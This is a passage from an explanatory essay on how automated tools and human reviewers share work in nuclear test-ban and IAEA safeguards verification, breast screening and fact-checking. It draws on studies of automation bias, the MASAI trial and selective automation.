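Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request and may search no more than 1,000 square kilometres. An error of a few dozen kilometres in an event's location could put the true site outside the search area, so the analysts' corrections are important even for events the software found. The six-day deadline also means the centre would need to be faster once the treaty was in force. If a state asked for an inspection on the day of an explosion, a bulletin that took ten days would appear after the inspectors had arrived.

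None of these inspection rules is in force yet, because 44 particular states must ratify the treaty first. Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still lacking, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

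In February 2026, an American official, Christopher Yeaw, accused China of a secret nuclear test near its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, he relied on a magnitude 2.75 signal at a station in Kazakhstan and said there was very little chance that it was anything but an explosion. He also alleged that China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground chamber. China denied the accusation.

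Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, said the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these were far below that level, so he said the data alone could not establish their cause. According to Swissinfo's *CTBTO confirma que hubo dos detonaciones en 2020 en China*, he added that the treaty's means of settling such disputes can be used only once the treaty is in force. Better software might find more signals this small, but somebody would still have to visit the site to learn what caused them.

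### The flash recorded in 1979

An earlier dispute was about whether people were right to discount an instrument's reading. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light near the Prince Edward Islands, between Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a brief flash followed by a longer one, and the satellite had sensors designed to detect this pattern. All 41 double flashes that Vela satellites had previously recorded came from nuclear tests.

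President Carter's science adviser convened a panel of scientists, led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to examine the signal. In 1980 the panel concluded that the signal probably did not come from a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out. The readings from the satellite's two light sensors differed in a way that they had not for known explosions, which suggested that the light came from something close to the satellite. The panel thought a tiny meteoroid might have struck the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight.

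Parts of the intelligence community read the evidence differently. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought a nuclear test more likely, and the Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds that it considered consistent with one. Many people now believe that Israel tested a weapon with South African help. Critics suspected that the panel's conclusion suited a government that did not want to confront Israel.

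If it was a test, the panel rejected a correct machine flag, but that alone does not make its reasoning algorithm aversion. The scientists examined the original record and found a specific anomaly in it, which is what a verification body would want reviewers to do. The 41 correct detections did not settle the matter, because those flashes had come from testing programmes that the United States already knew about. It was harder to decide how much weight one odd reading deserved against the rest of the evidence, and people with access to much of the same data could not agree.

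The satellite's record could not settle this because the doubt was about the satellite itself. The test-ban treaty provides for 11 ocean stations, 60 infrasound stations, and stations that sample the air for radioactive material, so a similar explosion today could leave evidence in several instruments that do not share the same faults.

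## The IAEA: automated review and the dispute over inspectors' judgment

Unlike the test-ban organisation's analysts, the IAEA's staff draw their own conclusion each year about every state with a safeguards agreement. States have long argued about how much the staff may decide for themselves. Software complicates the argument because it influences which evidence the staff look at.

Most of that evidence comes initially from states. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the agency receives about 700,000 entries a year in states' accounts of their nuclear material. Inspectors check these accounts on site by measuring material, taking samples and confirming that each plant matches its declared design, and they also do desk work. Cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved or opened something between visits,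 and someone has to review the footage. At the end of 2013, 278 camera and radiation systems were sending data to the agency from 123 facilities. Analysts compare the results with satellite images, trade data and scientific papers.

### Tools in use and tools under test

Video review is an obvious candidate for automation. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (Thomas, Passerini and colleagues, 2021) reports that inspectors at some facilities spend several working days reviewing a single month of footage. Eight former inspectors and other specialists interviewed for *Hey Inspecta!* (Smartt, Gastelum and colleagues, 2021) named video review among the most difficult, tedious or error-prone tasks.

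In January 2025, the IAEA held a workshop with 30 outside experts. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), describes AI as already saving effort in finding and prioritising relevant public information and in reviewing surveillance footage. It also states that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

The agency's use of machine learning on satellite images is less clear. Parada and colleagues listed it among existing uses in 2024, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has also mentioned it, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*. But the workshop report recommends developing internal tests of how well software reads satellite images under safeguards conditions. Until such tests exist, the agency will have trouble estimating what its analysts would miss by relying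 on the software.

| Tool | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Motion detection in surveillance video | Customary method |
| Finding and prioritising public information | In use |
| Detector for spent fuel casks | Linked to the agency's review software; results reported from tests |
| Sandia's video anomaly detector | Handed to the agency; no published account of routine use |
| Models combining images and language | Proposed for exploration |

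The cask detector looks for the heavy containers that carry used reactor fuel. Thomas and colleagues built their first version from 2,384 images taken by 23 cameras in five facilities, training it on about 1,900 images and testing it on 475 others. It scored 92.9 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed casks and false detections. They drew the test images at random from the same collection, so the score does not measure how well the detector would work at a new facility.

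By 2024, the agency had connected a cask detector to its review software, as Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024) describe in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*. The detector follows casks from cooling ponds to dry storage at one type of reactor and flags the movements for an inspector to interpret. In tests, it was far more accurate than motion detection, which is what inspectors have now.

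The software can also create a report template prefilled with a list of events. This saves typing, but it makes missed events harder to notice than false ones, because an inspector sees every false event on the list and can delete it, while nothing in the template shows that an event is missing.

### A detector trained only on normal activity

A cask detector finds only casks. Nobody can list everything an operator might do wrong, so researchers at Sandia built a detector that learns what ordinary activity looks like and marks departures from it. Smith, Hannasch and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Learning Method For Spatio-temporal Detection Of Atypical Activity*, describe the process:

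1. Someone selects video of typical activity at the facility, without having to label anything in it.
2. A neural network learns to predict each frame of the video from the frames before it.
3. The software compares its predictions for new footage with what the camera actually recorded.
4. Frames that differ greatly from the prediction receive a high score.

One version of the score is the mean squared error:

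Score = (1/N) × sum of (P − A)² over all pixels

Here N is the number of pixels, P is the predicted brightness of a pixel and A is its actual brightness. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an object that completely changes 1 percent of the pixels scores 0.01, the same as a slight change in lighting that alters every pixel by 0.1. A small object can therefore be hard to distinguish from a flickering lamp by the score alone. The researchers tried other ways of comparing frames and listed small, fast objects as a subject for further work.

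In *Spatio-Temporal Anomaly Detection in Video*, Smith, Rutkowski and colleagues (2019) tested the detector at a Sandia irradiation facility, using two cameras of the type the IAEA uses. Staff moved a container about five feet tall into and out of a vault in the floor. The network was trained only on containers leaving, and it gave much higher anomaly scores to containers entering, so it had learned the direction of movement as well as the container's appearance. Reflections on water were hard to predict, but the container's movement had a larger effect on the scores.

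This was an easy test because the object was large and the researchers had staged the anomaly. In 2019, Smith and colleagues still wanted to know whether the detector would flag too much during a normal day. Some of the footage in the 2021 evaluation had also been used in training.

The reviewer sees a line graph of the score over time, the frame where the score peaks, and a heat map showing where that frame differs from the prediction. The reviewer then has to decide whether a peak shows a harmless visitor or a movement the operator must explain, and whether to watch the footage where the score stays low. In Sandia's image-search experiments, people often overlooked targets outside the marked area, so a heat map could make a second, less obvious anomaly in the same frame harder to notice.

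The detector's main weakness is that it learns to treat routine activity as normal. Rutkowski, Smith and colleagues (2019) warn in *FY20 Kickoff for NA-24I Deep Learning Project using PredNet* that the software will not flag anything an operator does every day for a year. An operator could therefore hide a forbidden activity by deliberately making it routine. The detector would also miss an activity that was already happening when someone chose the training footage. Rutkowski and colleagues planned to give the IAEA a statement of these limits along with the code and advice on setting thresholds. They also pointed out that a trained model can roughly reproduce the footage it learned from, so it needs the same protection as the video.

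Other detectors could partly make up for this weakness. A cask detector can flag every cask movement, however routine, so that an inspector can compare the movements with the operator's declarations. *Characterizing Long-Term Behavior Patterns and Anomalies in Surveillance Videos* (Gooding, 2025) describes methods under development for finding patterns over longer periods. Neither approach helps if an ordinary cask is moved as declared but contains the wrong fuel, which inspectors can discover only by measuring the fuel.

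*AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL* (Shoman, 2024) reports that Sandia has transferred the detector to the IAEA. Transfer is an early stage of adoption, and a trial with real inspectors and ordinary footage would still be needed to show whether the detector helps them.

### What zero tolerance for misses would require

The IAEA's safeguards department has said it has "zero tolerance for false negatives" (missed detections) in some machine-learning tools, as Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues report in *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools*. The 2021 slides on the video detector, which have an IAEA co-author, give the milder requirement of a "low tolerance".

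No test can demonstrate a miss rate of literally zero. If software finds all of n known events in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After a perfect result on 475 events, for example, the miss rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. To show that the rate was below one in a thousand, the agency would need to test the software on about 3,000 events without a miss. Even then, the result would apply only to events like those in the test.

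Lowering the threshold to get closer to zero missed events can use up the time the tool was meant to save. Suppose an inspector takes 24 hours to review a month of footage, and flagging 2 percent of it catches 95 events in 100. Reviewing the flagged footage then takes about half an hour. If the faintest of the other five events scores no higher than a passing shadow, catching it might mean flagging half the footage, which takes 12 hours to review. These numbers are invented, but the last few events will usually add the most review time because they look the most ordinary.

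Even if software flagged every event, inspectors would still miss some, because they sometimes dismiss correct flags. It would be more practical to require that inspectors using a tool miss fewer events than they do now. Inspectors already use motion detection, and Gooding describes manual review as prone to errors caused by fatigue. Requiring zero misses could rule out a tool that would reduce them.

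Software, however, may miss the same kind of event every time, and an operator who discovers this can exploit it more easily than an inspector's fairly unpredictable lapses. The agency therefore has good reason to demand near-perfect detection of a few well-defined events, such as a cask leaving a pond. For everything else, it could use the software to decide which footage inspectors watch first and have them watch a random sample of the rest.

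### Maps and voice assistants during inspections

An aid can also narrow what inspectors notice on site. At a nuclear facility, an inspector usually follows an escort and has to notice if the escort takes a roundabout route or avoids part of the building. In *Human Performance Testing for Cognitive Science-Informed Information Provision*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues tested whether a map would help. A map directs attention to some features of a building and away from others, even though it makes no recommendations.

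The researchers took 60 Sandia staff on a guided tour of a two-storey industrial building and pointed out eight landmarks. One group had no map, another studied a map beforehand, and a third studied the map and carried it on the tour. Afterwards, participants pointed towards the landmarks, found a short route between two of them, drew the tour on a map, and said which of 24 pictured items they had seen.

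Those who carried the map pointed to the landmarks significantly more accurately than those without one. Studying it beforehand gave a smaller improvement that could have been due to chance. The map made no clear difference to how well people found the short route or drew the tour.

The evidence that the map reduced what people noticed is weaker. People carrying it were the least accurate at recognising things nobody had pointed out, but the difference was not statistically significant. They took significantly longer to answer than people without a map, which Gastelum and colleagues interpret as a sign of less attention to their surroundings. Sandia National Laboratories, summarising the whole project, advises inspectors to study a map in advance but leave it outside if awareness of their surroundings is important. This precaution is sensible because it has little downside, but the 60-person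 experiment does not firmly establish that it helps.

The same team asked 15 staff to compare an inspector's list of items with a facility's list. People worked fastest when the two lists were in roughly the same order, but they also missed more numbers with two digits swapped, apparently because they expected the entries to match. The screen's background colour sometimes changed during the task. About half the participants noticed most of the changes, and the rest noticed very few.

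Sandia later studied an aid that does make judgments. Its researchers have built a prototype assistant called Inspecta, which can help check seals and respond to speech. In separate experiments, reported in *Trust Factors in Voice User Interfaces for International Nuclear Safeguards Inspectors*, Coram, Divis and colleagues (2024) used a simulated voice assistant to find out when people rely too much on its advice. The participants were online workers in the United States, 237 in one study and 158 in another.

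Each participant looked at 75 seals and decided whether to keep or replace them. The assistant read out each seal's number and said whether the seal showed tampering or normal wear. Its mistakes followed a fixed pattern:

| What the assistant reported | Number of seals | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering, correctly | 20 | Replace |
| Tampering, wrongly | 10 | Keep |
| Normal wear, wrongly | 5 | Replace |
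| Normal wear, correctly | 32 | Keep |
| Normal wear, correctly, but with the wrong seal number | 8 | Replace |

The assistant was therefore right about tampering for 80 percent of the seals, but about both tampering and the number for only 69 percent. Participants followed its advice in about a third of the cases where it was wrong about tampering, even though they tended to underestimate its reliability. Skitka's students had also shown low trust and high reliance.

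In one study, some participants also heard how confident the assistant was in its warnings of tampering. They followed wrong advice less often and dealt with false alarms faster than the others. Stating the confidence more precisely made no significant difference, so "medium confidence" seemed to work about as well as "64.9 percent".

But participants often failed to notice wrong seal numbers, and those who heard the assistant's confidence or the location of the damage missed more of them. The assistant gave these details only when it reported tampering, and it reported the seals with wrong numbers as normal. The details therefore seem to have made people concentrate on tampering throughout the task, even when they heard none. In a real inspection, a wrong number could mean that someone has replaced the seal.

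Coram and colleagues recommend giving confidence information while protecting secondary tasks from this loss of attention. For example, an inspector might check the number before the assistant comments on damage. The results may not transfer directly, because none of the participants were inspectors and a third of the seals showed tampering, which is probably much rarer in real inspections.

### From uniform criteria to the State-level concept

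These studies assume that someone has already decided where to inspect. For many years, the IAEA made that decision largely by rule. Its safeguards criteria, developed in the late 1980s, set out how often and how intensively inspectors should check each type of facility. Inspectors had to be able to detect a diversion within one month for material that could go directly into a weapon, three months if that material was in used fuel, and a year for other material. The required probability of detection was 20, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection.

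The criteria assumed that any state might have everything else it needed to make a nuclear explosive. Two states with the same kind of reactor could therefore expect much the same inspections, whatever else the agency knew about them.

The weakness of this approach became clear in the early 1990s, when a secret weapons programme that the IAEA had missed was discovered in Iraq. Inspectors had concentrated on what states declared. Uniform rules also send the most inspectors to the states with the most declared material, which are not necessarily the ones hiding something.

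The agency responded by looking at each state as a whole. From 1997, states could accept an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In 2001, the agency began writing individual inspection plans for states that had accepted the protocol and where it had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. It began calling this approach the State-level concept in 2004, and by 2013 it had individual plans for 53 states.

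Each plan begins with the technically possible ways the state could obtain material for a weapon. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) gives the example of a state that has only a reactor. Such a state could divert used fuel and extract the plutonium at a secret plant. One aim would then be to detect work on plutonium extraction, perhaps by taking samples at research institutes. Staff rank the possible routes and aims by importance, which helps determine how often inspectors visit and what they do.

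### The objections and the secretariat's reply

Member states asked for an explanation in 2012, and several had further questions when the Board of Governors discussed the resulting report in September 2013. The secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, held six technical meetings with them before issuing a longer document in 2014, which contained assurances that indicate what the critics feared.

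One fear was that if staff could weigh everything they knew about a state, their opinions of its government might influence how often they inspected it. The information could also come from other governments, including rivals with reasons to supply only what was damaging.

The other concern was unequal treatment, since states with the same legal obligations and similar facilities could receive different inspections. The 2013 report confirmed that on-site inspection effort was generally lower than before for states with the additional protocol and a clean overall conclusion. Supporters could call this efficient because those states had already earned trust, but a state that had declined the voluntary protocol could see the difference as a penalty.

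The secretariat replied that it would use only six kinds of information specific to a state:

- its type of safeguards agreement and the agency's existing conclusion about it;
- its nuclear industry and related technical abilities;
- the technical ability of its own system for tracking nuclear material;
- whether the agency can use particular measures there, such as remote cameras;
- how the state and the agency cooperate on safeguards;
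- the agency's experience of working there.

It described these factors as objective and free of political considerations, and the 2013 report added that they were "not used to rate or grade States". Analysing possible routes to a weapon would not involve judging whether a state intended to take them. The secretariat also promised common procedures, a committee to review every new plan, and consultation with the state concerned. Most information would still come from states and inspections. The old criteria would remain the main basis for work at declared facilities in states without the clean overall conclusion.

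This reply is stronger for some factors than others. The type of agreement is a matter of fact, and so is whether the agency can install a remote camera. Cooperation is harder to assess, because late reports and delayed visas can be counted, but how responsive a state is to questions is partly a matter of opinion. Even when every factor is a fact, somebody has to decide how much a late report matters compared with a laboratory that can handle plutonium.

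The two sides also meant different things by equality. Critics could reasonably want similar facilities to receive similar inspections, while the secretariat promised to follow the same procedure for all states with the same type of agreement. That procedure can produce very different inspection plans for different states, and it sometimes has to for the State-level concept to be useful.

The Board took note of the 2014 document, which is weaker than approving it. A delegation welcomed the decision at the General Assembly, according to a United Nations record. At the agency's General Conference that September, Brazil proposed adding a paragraph based on the document to a resolution, according to an IAEA committee record (2014). The agency went on to complete plans for five more states in 2018, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019). In practice, the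 secretariat kept its discretion, and states gained written promises they could use to judge how it exercised that discretion.

### Whether an automated ranking would answer the critics

A program that ranked states for inspection would apply the same calculation to every state, but somebody would have to choose that calculation, so some subjectivity would remain. In the invented example below, two states have scores from 0 to 10 on three measures, where a higher score is a reason for more inspections.

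| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive material | 8 | 3 |
| Late reports | 2 | 6 |
| Unanswered questions | 2 | 7 |
| Total with weights of 60, 20 and 20 percent | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Total with weights of 40, 30 and 30 percent | 4.4 | 5.1 |

State A ranks first under one set of weights, and State B ranks first under the other. Both sets are defensible, and the facts about the two states don't determine which one to use. An official who once made this judgment separately for each country would now make it once for all of them when setting the weights.

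Letting software learn the weights from past inspections would not avoid the problem. The agency has found more irregularities where it has looked harder, so the program might send inspectors back to the same states. It would also learn little about undeclared sites from records made mostly at declared ones. Public information creates a similar imbalance, since software can find more about a state whose scientists publish widely and whose press is free.

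A ranking would still address part of the objection by stopping staff from quietly applying one standard to a friendly state and another to an unfriendly one. The agency could test for bias by running the same record under different countries' names, which is much harder to do with a committee that knows the countries. States could also argue about the weights before anyone knew whom they would favour.

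That debate would be hard to hold in public, because a state that knew the weights could reduce its score without changing anything important. For example, it might send its reports on time while hiding a laboratory. A group of experts from different states could examine the weights in confidence, but other governments would then have to trust the group.

The agency has also promised not to rate or grade states. Giving each country a single score would effectively break that promise. Ranking buildings, images or hours of video within one country would be easier to reconcile with it, and is closer to what the agency's tools do now. Such a ranking can still lead to unequal treatment if the software works better in some countries than in others, so the agency would need to compare the software's error rates across countries.

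How much a ranking changed inspections would depend on how free staff were to depart from it. Tax and workplace inspectorates, discussed later, provide field evidence on this. If IAEA staff had to justify every override but not their decisions to follow the ranking, most would probably follow it. The agency would then be back to applying rules mechanically, which the State-level concept was supposed to end, and states would find the new rules harder to understand than the old criteria.

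## Breast screening and fact-checking: which cases a person should read

An agency looking for hidden nuclear activity may never learn what its analysts missed, so it is hard to test a new way of dividing the work. In breast screening, many of the cancers that readers overlook are found within a couple of years, so researchers can test whole workflows on tens of thousands of real images and count the misses. Cancer is also rare in screening, as targets are in verification. Radiologists find it in about five or six of every 1,000 women screened.

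### Wrong suggestions and experienced radiologists

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

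| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Most | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The least experienced group of radiologists had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. They were the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category. But even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

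This drop does not isolate the effect of automation bias. Every reading came with a suggestion, so there is no unaided baseline, and radiologists might have found those 12 images harder anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the experiment measured responses to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product.

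The least experienced radiologists also relied too little on correct suggestions, departing from about a fifth of them. Weighting the table's figures by the share of right and wrong suggestions gives an overall score of about 62 percent for this group and 71 percent for the most experienced. Copying every suggestion for the 40 images would have scored 70 percent, so the least experienced would have done better by copying, even though three suggestions in ten were wrong.

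*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did include unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, looking for aneurysms (bulges in arteries that can burst). On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, the least experienced readers saw nothing remarkable in 63 percent of their unaided readings but only 23 percent of their readings with the AI. For the most experienced, it was 63 percent both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the result fits Sandia's finding that experts resisted wrong boxes around cooling towers. Experts may resist wrong marks because a mark, unlike a BI-RADS category, shows them what to check.

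### The Swedish screening trial

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with a workflow in which software helped decide how many radiologists would read each one. The software gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 to 10, the software's marks on suspicious areas. The researchers reserved the second reader for the top score because cancer is much more common at that score, according to The Hospitalist.

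Springer Medicine gives the results of an interim analysis, with about 40,000 women in each group.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 861 | 817 |
| Cancers found | 244 | 203 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings, found 41 more cancers and recalled 44 more women. The number of women recalled who did not have cancer was therefore almost the same in both groups (617 with AI and 614 without). The difference in cancers found was not yet statistically significant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI group had 29 percent more detected cancers in the full trial.

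Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if some of them would otherwise have done harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. These figures cover the whole trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women.

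The trial was designed to show that the AI workflow was not more than 20 percent worse. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so it passed narrowly, with the upper end of the interval just below the limit of 1.20. The 12 percent reduction could easily be due to chance, so Lund University's headline overstates the result when it announces fewer missed cancers.

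The stronger result was for sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, a statistically significant difference, and screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups. But sensitivity can rise because screening finds more cancers, even if it misses only slightly fewer. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 76 more, while there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, or only 11 fewer.

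Some of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening, in which case the AI found them earlier. Others might never have caused harm. The second explanation is less likely to account for most of them, because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for cancers confined to the place where they began, which are more often harmless.

### How a tool that misleads readers can still help

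Dratsch and colleagues measured how well radiologists did when advice was wrong, while the Swedish trial measured results across all cases. If e is the share of suggestions that are wrong, and R and W are a reader's accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, then:

Overall accuracy = (1 − e)·R + e·W

The most experienced radiologists were correct in 82.3 percent of cases when the tool's suggestion was right (R) and 45.5 percent when it was wrong (W). Their overall accuracy would therefore be 71 percent if 30 percent of suggestions were wrong, and just over 80 percent if 5 percent were wrong. If they would score 75 percent without the tool (an invented figure), it would help them as long as fewer than about one suggestion in five was wrong. This calculation assumes that readers do not become less careful as the tool improves, which Sandia's experiments give some reason to doubt.

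The Swedish workflow also limited the harm a wrong score could do, because one radiologist still read the mammogram even when the score was low. The score mainly determined which mammograms got a second reading, and these were the ones most likely to show cancer. The AI group also had suspicious areas marked on the images, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the marks and how much from targeting the second readings.

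### Fact-checking with a stated probability

Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each AI output as one remedy, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, last revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied how people use such probabilities and reported a two-stage experiment on fact-checking.

In the first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of which were true. Each statement came with a probability that it was true, estimated by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Participants could search the web, earned a bonus for each correct answer, and learned the right answer afterwards. The researchers had adjusted the probabilities to match the model's record, so about 80 percent of the statements shown with a probability of 80 percent were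 true.

Overall, people were right about 73.5 percent of the statements, almost the same as the 73.3 percent they would have scored by copying the AI. But they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. The table gives estimates at three levels of AI confidence.

| AI's probability that the statement is true (%) | AI alone correct (%) | People shown that probability correct (%) |
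|---|---|---|
| 24 | 76 | 73 |
| 57 | 57 | 64 |
| 81 | 81 | 79 |

People helped most when the AI was unsure. When the AI gave a statement a 50 percent probability of being true, it was no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62 percent of the time. When it put the probability below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have done better to follow it. They also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure.

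People changed their minds too little, even though they put less effort into forming their own view. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this reluctance to update mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements that people rated as certainly false, 29 percent were true. The researchers estimate that people's accuracy would have risen by 1.7 percentage points if they had weighted their own information correctly, but by only 0.1 if they had weighted the AI correctly. People did not particularly distrust the AI, so algorithm aversion was not the main cause.

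Professionals may differ. In earlier research, Agarwal and other colleagues found that radiologists gave about the right weight to their own information but too little to the AI's. This need not conflict with the mammogram experiment, because someone who gives an AI too little weight can still give it enough to be misled when it is wrong.

### The case for automating confident decisions

The rule that Agarwal and colleagues propose follows from comparing the last two columns of the table. Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and V(x) the share of statements that people get right after seeing x. If the probabilities are accurate, the AI alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two numbers. The rule is:

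- if V(x) is at least max(x, 1 − x), a person decides;
- otherwise, the AI decides alone.

With GPT-4o, people decided when x was between 0.33 and 0.69, which covered a little under half of the statements. In the second stage, the researchers tested their predictions by having new participants work under several arrangements.

| Who decided | What people saw | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | No AI probability for each statement | 68.9 |
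| People | AI's probability | 72.3 |
| AI | Not applicable | 73.3 |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No AI probability for each statement | 74.7 |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | AI's probability | 74.9 |

Selective automation, in which the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people judged the rest, did better than either people with AI advice or the AI alone. Showing people the AI's probabilities for their cases made no significant difference. Almost all the benefit came from giving each case to whichever of the two was better at it. Selective automation with the probabilities shown also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20.

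Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, the model alone judged 86.4 percent of the statements correctly. If people saw its probabilities and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent. Selective automation would reach 86.7 percent, with people deciding about 14 percent of the statements. The last two figures are predictions. No new participants took part, and the calculation assumes that people would respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. The researchers also checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

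For fact-checking of this kind, the argument for automating confident cases is strong. The researchers predicted the results of the second stage to within 1.6 percentage points, and paying people to review the confident cases would make the answers worse.

### When the inspected party can make the software confident

The argument depends on the probabilities being accurate. Agarwal and colleagues consider this a fairly weak requirement, since anyone with a sample of cases whose answers are known can correct the probabilities, and correct them again if conditions change slowly. Tumours and Wikipedia statements do not adapt to the software that checks them, but a state that is hiding something can change conditions quickly, and the verification body may not learn the right answer for years.

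Suppose software closes 9,000 of 10,000 images as harmless, giving each a 0.1 percent chance of showing a forbidden site. If those probabilities are right, the closed images contain about nine sites. Now suppose a state disguises five more sites so well that their images receive the same score and are closed without anyone reading them. The software's accuracy on the closed images falls from 99.90 to about 99.84 percent, too small a change for anyone to notice even if they knew the correct answer for every image.

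The rule also counts both kinds of error equally, while a verification body would usually consider a missed site far worse than a false alarm. Agarwal and colleagues allow for other objectives, and a simple version for closing images would be to have a person read an image whenever:

(x + q)·d·L > r

Here x is the software's probability that the image shows a forbidden site, and q is the additional chance that it shows one disguised to fool the software. If there is a site, d is the chance that a reader would recognise it and L is the loss from missing it. The staff time needed to read the image is r. If a miss is as bad as losing 10,000 hours of staff time, a reading takes six minutes, and readers recognise half of the sites, a person should read any image with more than a one in 50,000 chance of showing a site. That would include all 9,000 images in the example.

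These figures are invented, and q is very hard to estimate, but the formula shows which facts matter. If the disguise also fools people, d is close to zero and the hours would be better used on another kind of evidence. If the body has too few analysts to read every image that qualifies, it should not rule one out solely because of a very low software score.

Automating confident flags is less dangerous than automating confident dismissals, because the people planning an inspection can still reject a wrong flag. An opponent could build decoys to waste their time, but decoys cost money and attract attention.

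The Swedish trial suggests a compromise in which one person, instead of two, reads each image that the software confidently dismisses. Researchers have tested this with rare targets, and it protects against software errors that a person can see. But it saves less than half of the reading, and it doesn't help an agency with too few analysts to read every image once. Such an agency could have people read a changing selection of the dismissed images, so that a state would not know which ones would go unread.

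Readers checking for the software's confident mistakes should not see its score first, because participants in the fact-checking experiment worked least when the AI was most confident. However, people who judged every statement were right 3.4 percentage points less often when they could not see the AI's probabilities. An organisation could recover some of this accuracy by having the first person read each case independently and sending disagreements to a second person.

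### What warnings about AI error achieve

Warning people that the AI makes mistakes is much cheaper than adding readers. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants decided whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. The AI was right on 50 of 60 pictures but always wrong on one type, where the split between the colours was 60 to 40. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without the AI.

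In the first experiment, the researchers told some students that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong. These students misjudged 13 percent of the pictures on which the AI erred, compared with 29 percent for students who had no such information. Students told that 80 percent were correct, which is the same fact, misjudged 20 percent of those pictures, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. In the second experiment, a general warning also reduced errors.

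The third experiment repeated the second and added people who never had the AI. Its results were less encouraging.

| Group | Errors on the AI's problem pictures while it was on (%) | Errors on the same type after it was off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Warned | 32 | 15 |
| Not warned | 35 | 24 |
| Never had the AI | 4 | 6 |

The warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. People who had never used the AI made hardly any errors, so the task was easy and the AI caused most of the mistakes made by those who used it. Over 80 percent of the participants with AI said they had noticed errors. On average they estimated the error rate at about 20 percent, close to the true 17 percent, but they still followed the AI.

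Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people after the AI was turned off. Their evidence is that the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group still did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the third experiment does not establish that the warning caused the improvement.

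Together, the experiments justify giving an error rate instead of a success rate, since doing so takes no extra effort. But they don't support relying on a warning to protect against a mistake that software makes every time. A warning about missed targets also did little in Sandia's letter experiments.

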